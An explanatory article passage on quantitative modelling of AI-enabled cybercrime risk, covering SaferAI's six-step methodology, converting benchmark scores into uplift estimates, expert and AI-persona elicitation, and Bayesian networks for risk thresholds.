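The uplift in total risk is 3.96. It is hard to divide this increase among the factors in dollars, because the answer depends on the order of the changes. Doubling the chance of success adds $4 million if it happens first and $7.92 million if it happens last. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition,

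ln 3.96 = ln 1.5 + ln 1.2 + ln 2 + ln 1.1,

so the order no longer matters, and the higher chance of success accounts for about half of the total. Murray and colleagues divide up their own results in this way. The shares explain where an increase came from, but they are a poor guide to where defenders should spend money. Halving the number of attackers would reduce the damage by exactly as much as halving their chance of success, so the better choice depends on what each would cost.

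Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for building such a model:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario down into the four factors, and the chance of success into the stages of an attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI can do, such as its scores on tests.
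5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range of estimates for the yearly damage.

The stages in the second step come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every stage does. The 4% in the invented case might come from three stages with chances of success of 40%, 50% and 20%. If AI raised these to 50%, 64% and 25%, the overall chance would double to 8%, although each stage's chance would rise by only about a quarter.

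Attackers can complete some stages by more than one method, and the models distinguish between attackers who can try every method and those who must commit to one. Suppose one method works 50% of the time and another 40%. If the methods succeed independently, an attacker who can try both succeeds with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70%. An attacker who must commit to one, and picks each equally often, succeeds 45% of the time. A fault tree with only AND and OR gates would represent the first case correctly but overstate the probability of success in the second.

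Even the third step involves a good deal of guesswork. Criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often conceal attacks, so the success rate without AI is uncertain.

### From a test score to a crime

For the fourth step, Murray and colleagues looked for tests whose tasks they could rank by difficulty, so that they could describe an AI by the hardest task it can solve. They chose Cybench, a set of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. Experts imagine an AI that can solve a given task and all the easier ones, then estimate the factors for attackers who use it.

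Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so their scores need converting. The best BountyBench result available to the team came from an OpenAI system that had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, though it had solved only two of them. The conversion treats solving a few hard tasks as equivalent to solving many easy ones, and nobody knows whether the two abilities would be equally useful to a criminal.

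Neither test measures how well an AI can deceive people, although many attacks begin with deception. For the stages of an attack that depend on deception, experts had to infer an AI's persuasive ability from its performance on technical tasks.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, when their "state of the art" on Cybench was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the 37 tasks Anthropic gave it. GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of the full set in May 2024. The published results for current AI therefore describe systems that are now a year old and should not be used as estimates for the systems of October 2026. The BountyBench score was already out of date when the simulations ran, because nobody had added newer systems to its public ranking, and the team thought this had probably made their estimates too low.

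The models have one higher setting, "saturation", for an AI that can solve the hardest tasks the experts considered. Once real systems reach that level, further progress cannot change the estimates until someone adds harder tasks and asks the experts again.

### Sampling the experts' answers

Experts give a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. A program fits a probability distribution to these answers. For quantities such as damage, it uses one with the mean

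(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6,

where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. If *a* is $0.2 million, *m* is $0.45 million and *b* is $4 million, the mean is $1 million, more than twice the most likely value.

The program then runs many rounds of Monte Carlo sampling. In each round, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Using one expert per round preserves any tendency that expert has to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout, unlike the 2023 reconstruction of Carlsmith's argument, which mixed different reviewers' opinions.

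The output is a range for the *expected* damage in a year, which is easily mistaken for a range of the damage that could actually occur. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks cost $0.1 million each and one costs $1 billion. The average is then about $1.1 million, the same as in the invented case with AI, so with 14.4 successes a year the expected damage is still about $15.8 million. But the damage would be only about $1.4 million in most years, and more than $1 billion in roughly one year in 70. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to allow for such extremes when estimating an average, and suggest modelling them separately.

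### Nine people and five personas

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine accepted. They worked on only one of the nine models, in which a criminal group breaks into a small firm, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them.

In discussion, experts raised obstacles that have little to do with an AI's technical ability. Some argued that the hardest part of entering the ransomware business is getting established criminals to accept a newcomer as a partner, and that AI does not make this easier. Others thought new groups might manage without partners, though victims are less likely to take an unknown group's threats seriously. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is excellent at programming would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

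The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed one. One expert gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

For the other eight models, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary specialists and had it make estimates as each of them. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

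In the ransomware model, which allows a direct comparison, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Errors in quantities compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success were each 70% too low, the total would be 0.3³, or less than 3%, of the correct figure. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. A few very high estimates had a large effect on the human average, so the simulated experts may have been too cautious or some of the human experts too alarmed, and there is no record of outcomes to check them against.

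The simulated experts also sometimes mistakenly expected less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, although by definition it could solve all the easier ones too. They disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, but all five were personas of a single system, so their opinions were not independent.

Jackson and colleagues also worry that the estimates come from the same kind of technology whose risks they are meant to measure. On Cybench, one of the two tests in SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied both the score and the estimates of what such a score would mean for crime. This is a good reason to have people repeat some of the estimates, though it doesn't prove that they are biased.

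### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with October 2025 AI than without AI, and higher still at saturation. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest uplift from October 2025 AI. None of the four factors was the main cause across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

Murray and colleagues also modelled ransomware attacks on small and large firms separately to see whether AI would let criminals move on to bigger victims. In their models, the number of groups attacking small firms rose, but the number attacking large firms hardly changed. The results for attacks on infrastructure were mixed.

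In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by a top state unit and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time might slow down or mislead a skilled attacker. The team also identified a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave a much narrower range with AI than the baseline had. In the earlier example, damage ranged from $0.2 million to $4 million, with a most likely value of $0.45 million and a mean of $1 million. If an expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to between $0.3 million and $0.9 million, the mean falls to $0.5 million, so the estimated damage halves even though the expert never claimed that AI makes attacks less harmful.

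The same problem could hide some of the uplift in the other seven scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results can help people set priorities. Using the results this way is reasonable for comparing factors within a scenario whose ranges are similar with and without AI. Using them to rank scenarios is riskier, because the narrowing lowers the estimates most where the baseline had a long upper tail.

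Two assumptions raise the estimates. One is that defenders do not improve their defences in response to AI. The other is that attackers can fully use an AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a system that anyone can download. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that attackers get this access. In the invented case, this factor should multiply only the extra $11.84 million, since the original attacks would continue without AI. A 50% chance of access would give an expected $9.92 million in total.

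### Which arrows are causal

An AI's test score is evidence of its abilities and does not cause crime. If a developer trained an AI on the answers to BountyBench, the AI's score and the estimated damage would both rise, even though criminals had gained nothing. In Pearl's notation, P(damage | score) differs from P(damage | do(score)). The arrows that leave the test scores therefore represent information rather than causes, as some of MTAIR's do.

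The network also contains less information about the stages of an attack than its diagram suggests. Experts estimated how likely each stage is to succeed if the previous one has succeeded. These estimates are enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but Murray and colleagues state that their factorisation does not support arbitrary inference. For example, it cannot always provide the chance that one stage succeeded given that another did.

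The three-stage attack shows why. Attackers pass the first stage 40% of the time, and half of those who pass it also pass the second. If nobody can pass the second stage without the first, then everyone who passes the second has passed the first. But suppose 20% of those who fail the first stage find another way to pass the second. Then only

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 62.5%

of those who pass the second stage have passed the first. The whole attack succeeds 4% of the time in both cases, because it requires every stage. An investigator who found traces of the second stage could not use the network to work out whether the first had happened.

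Interventions on the four factors are easier to interpret. If better backups halve the damage per attack and the other factors stay the same, total damage halves. The weak point is the assumption that the other factors stay the same. If defenders in the invented case reduce the chance of success from 8% to 4%, expected damage falls to $7.92 million. Lower profits might also persuade 10 of the 30 groups to give up, which would reduce it further to $5.28 million. Murray and colleagues mention that more successful attacks could attract more attackers, but in their models the number of attackers depends on a test score, not on how profitable attacks are.

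### A network for a threshold

A month later, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different use of Bayesian networks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) would use them to estimate the probability that an AI system crosses a limit beyond which its risk is intolerable.

Many AI companies already publish such limits, but often define them with words like "meaningful" or "significant", and treat a system as either over the limit or under it. A few have used numbers. The company Magic, for example, set its limit partly at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. Jackson and colleagues offer a sample threshold, which an AI crosses if it changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can prevent attacks and recover from them, or if it changes the threat rapidly or dramatically.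 They concede that this wording is still vague, and propose to make it measurable by breaking it into variables that evaluators can track.

Defences are among those variables. In an invented example, attackers have a 60% chance of having the weaker AI and a 40% chance of having the stronger one. Defences are equally likely to be weak or strong, whichever AI the attackers have. The table gives the probability of crossing the threshold for each combination of AI and defences.

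| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 10% | 0% |
| Stronger AI | 50% | 10% |

The overall probability that the AI crosses the threshold is 15%. If a test shows that the AI is the stronger kind, this rises to 30%. Conversely, if incidents show that the AI has crossed the threshold, the probability that it is the stronger kind rises from 40% to 80%. If every firm adopted strong defences, the probability of crossing would fall to 4%. The 4% figure is correct only if the defences themselves lower the probability, rather than something else about the firms that buy them, such as better staff training.

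SaferAI's models could also represent better defences, but an analyst would first have to estimate new success rates for them. The threshold network is more convenient for comparing defences, but SaferAI's models give a result in dollars, which people can compare with any limit they choose. Jackson and colleagues accept that a network cannot determine which risks are intolerable, because that is a question for society.

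They also describe how to combine experts' opinions with data. An expert's estimate can count as a set of imaginary observations, and the more confident the expert, the larger the set. Suppose an expert thinks 20% of attacks of a certain kind succeed, and this estimate counts as 10 attacks, 2 of them successful. If investigators later find 6 successes in 20 real attacks, the new estimate is (2 + 6)/(10 + 20), or about 27%. As real cases accumulate, the expert's opinion matters less.

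Good data are scarce even for phishing, which Jackson and colleagues chose as their case study. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in messages from an automated AI system, about the same share as for messages written by human experts and far more than the 12% for traditional attacks. This is useful evidence of how persuasive AI can be, but a click does not always lead to a loss, and the experiment could not measure how many criminals would use such a system. Recorded phishing attacks also quadrupled between the second quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025, but that period began more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the increase alone does not show how much AI contributed.

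### Three unsolved problems

Members of both teams helped to write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al., September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. One problem it discusses is that parameters are often correlated. SaferAI's models account for some of this correlation because one test score affects several stages of an attack, so an improvement in AI raises the parameters for all those stages together. But two AI systems with the same score could differ in how well they avoid detection, which would also affect several stages at once. A separate node for that ability would require more estimates from experts who are already hard to recruit.

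Validating AI risk models is even harder, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened, whereas insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. There is more data on cybercrime than on most other areas of AI risk, but sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also be difficult to find out how often attacks succeed without it, and researchers may have to run experiments in which only some participants have AI.

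In the meantime, the workshop paper suggests checking whether a model is at least internally consistent. Analysts can vary each input to see how much the result changes, or test whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the estimates. These checks find fragile conclusions, but a model can pass them and still be wrong. If every damage figure in the invented case were ten times too low, the uplift would still be 3.96 and success would still account for half of it, but the dollar amounts, which a regulator would compare with a limit, would be wrong.

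Researchers also don't agree on which kind of model to use. Fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams all have supporters, and two teams that model the same danger in different forms may struggle to compare their results. Many participants in the workshop expected the field to need several models, since a model that shows whether an AI has crossed a threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard works best. They also saw value in running several models of the same risk. Two models might give different estimates of the damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, which would be enough to choose a safeguard.

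Weather forecasters combine models in a similar way and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no record of past predictions to compare, so any weights would be another judgement. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence if they rely on the same tests and the same few experts.

How good a model needs to be depends on its purpose. Each of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers a narrow part of cybercrime, so even if all the estimates were correct, their sum would be a lower bound on the total damage. A regulator could use that sum to show that an AI system exceeds a limit on damage, but not that it stays below one.
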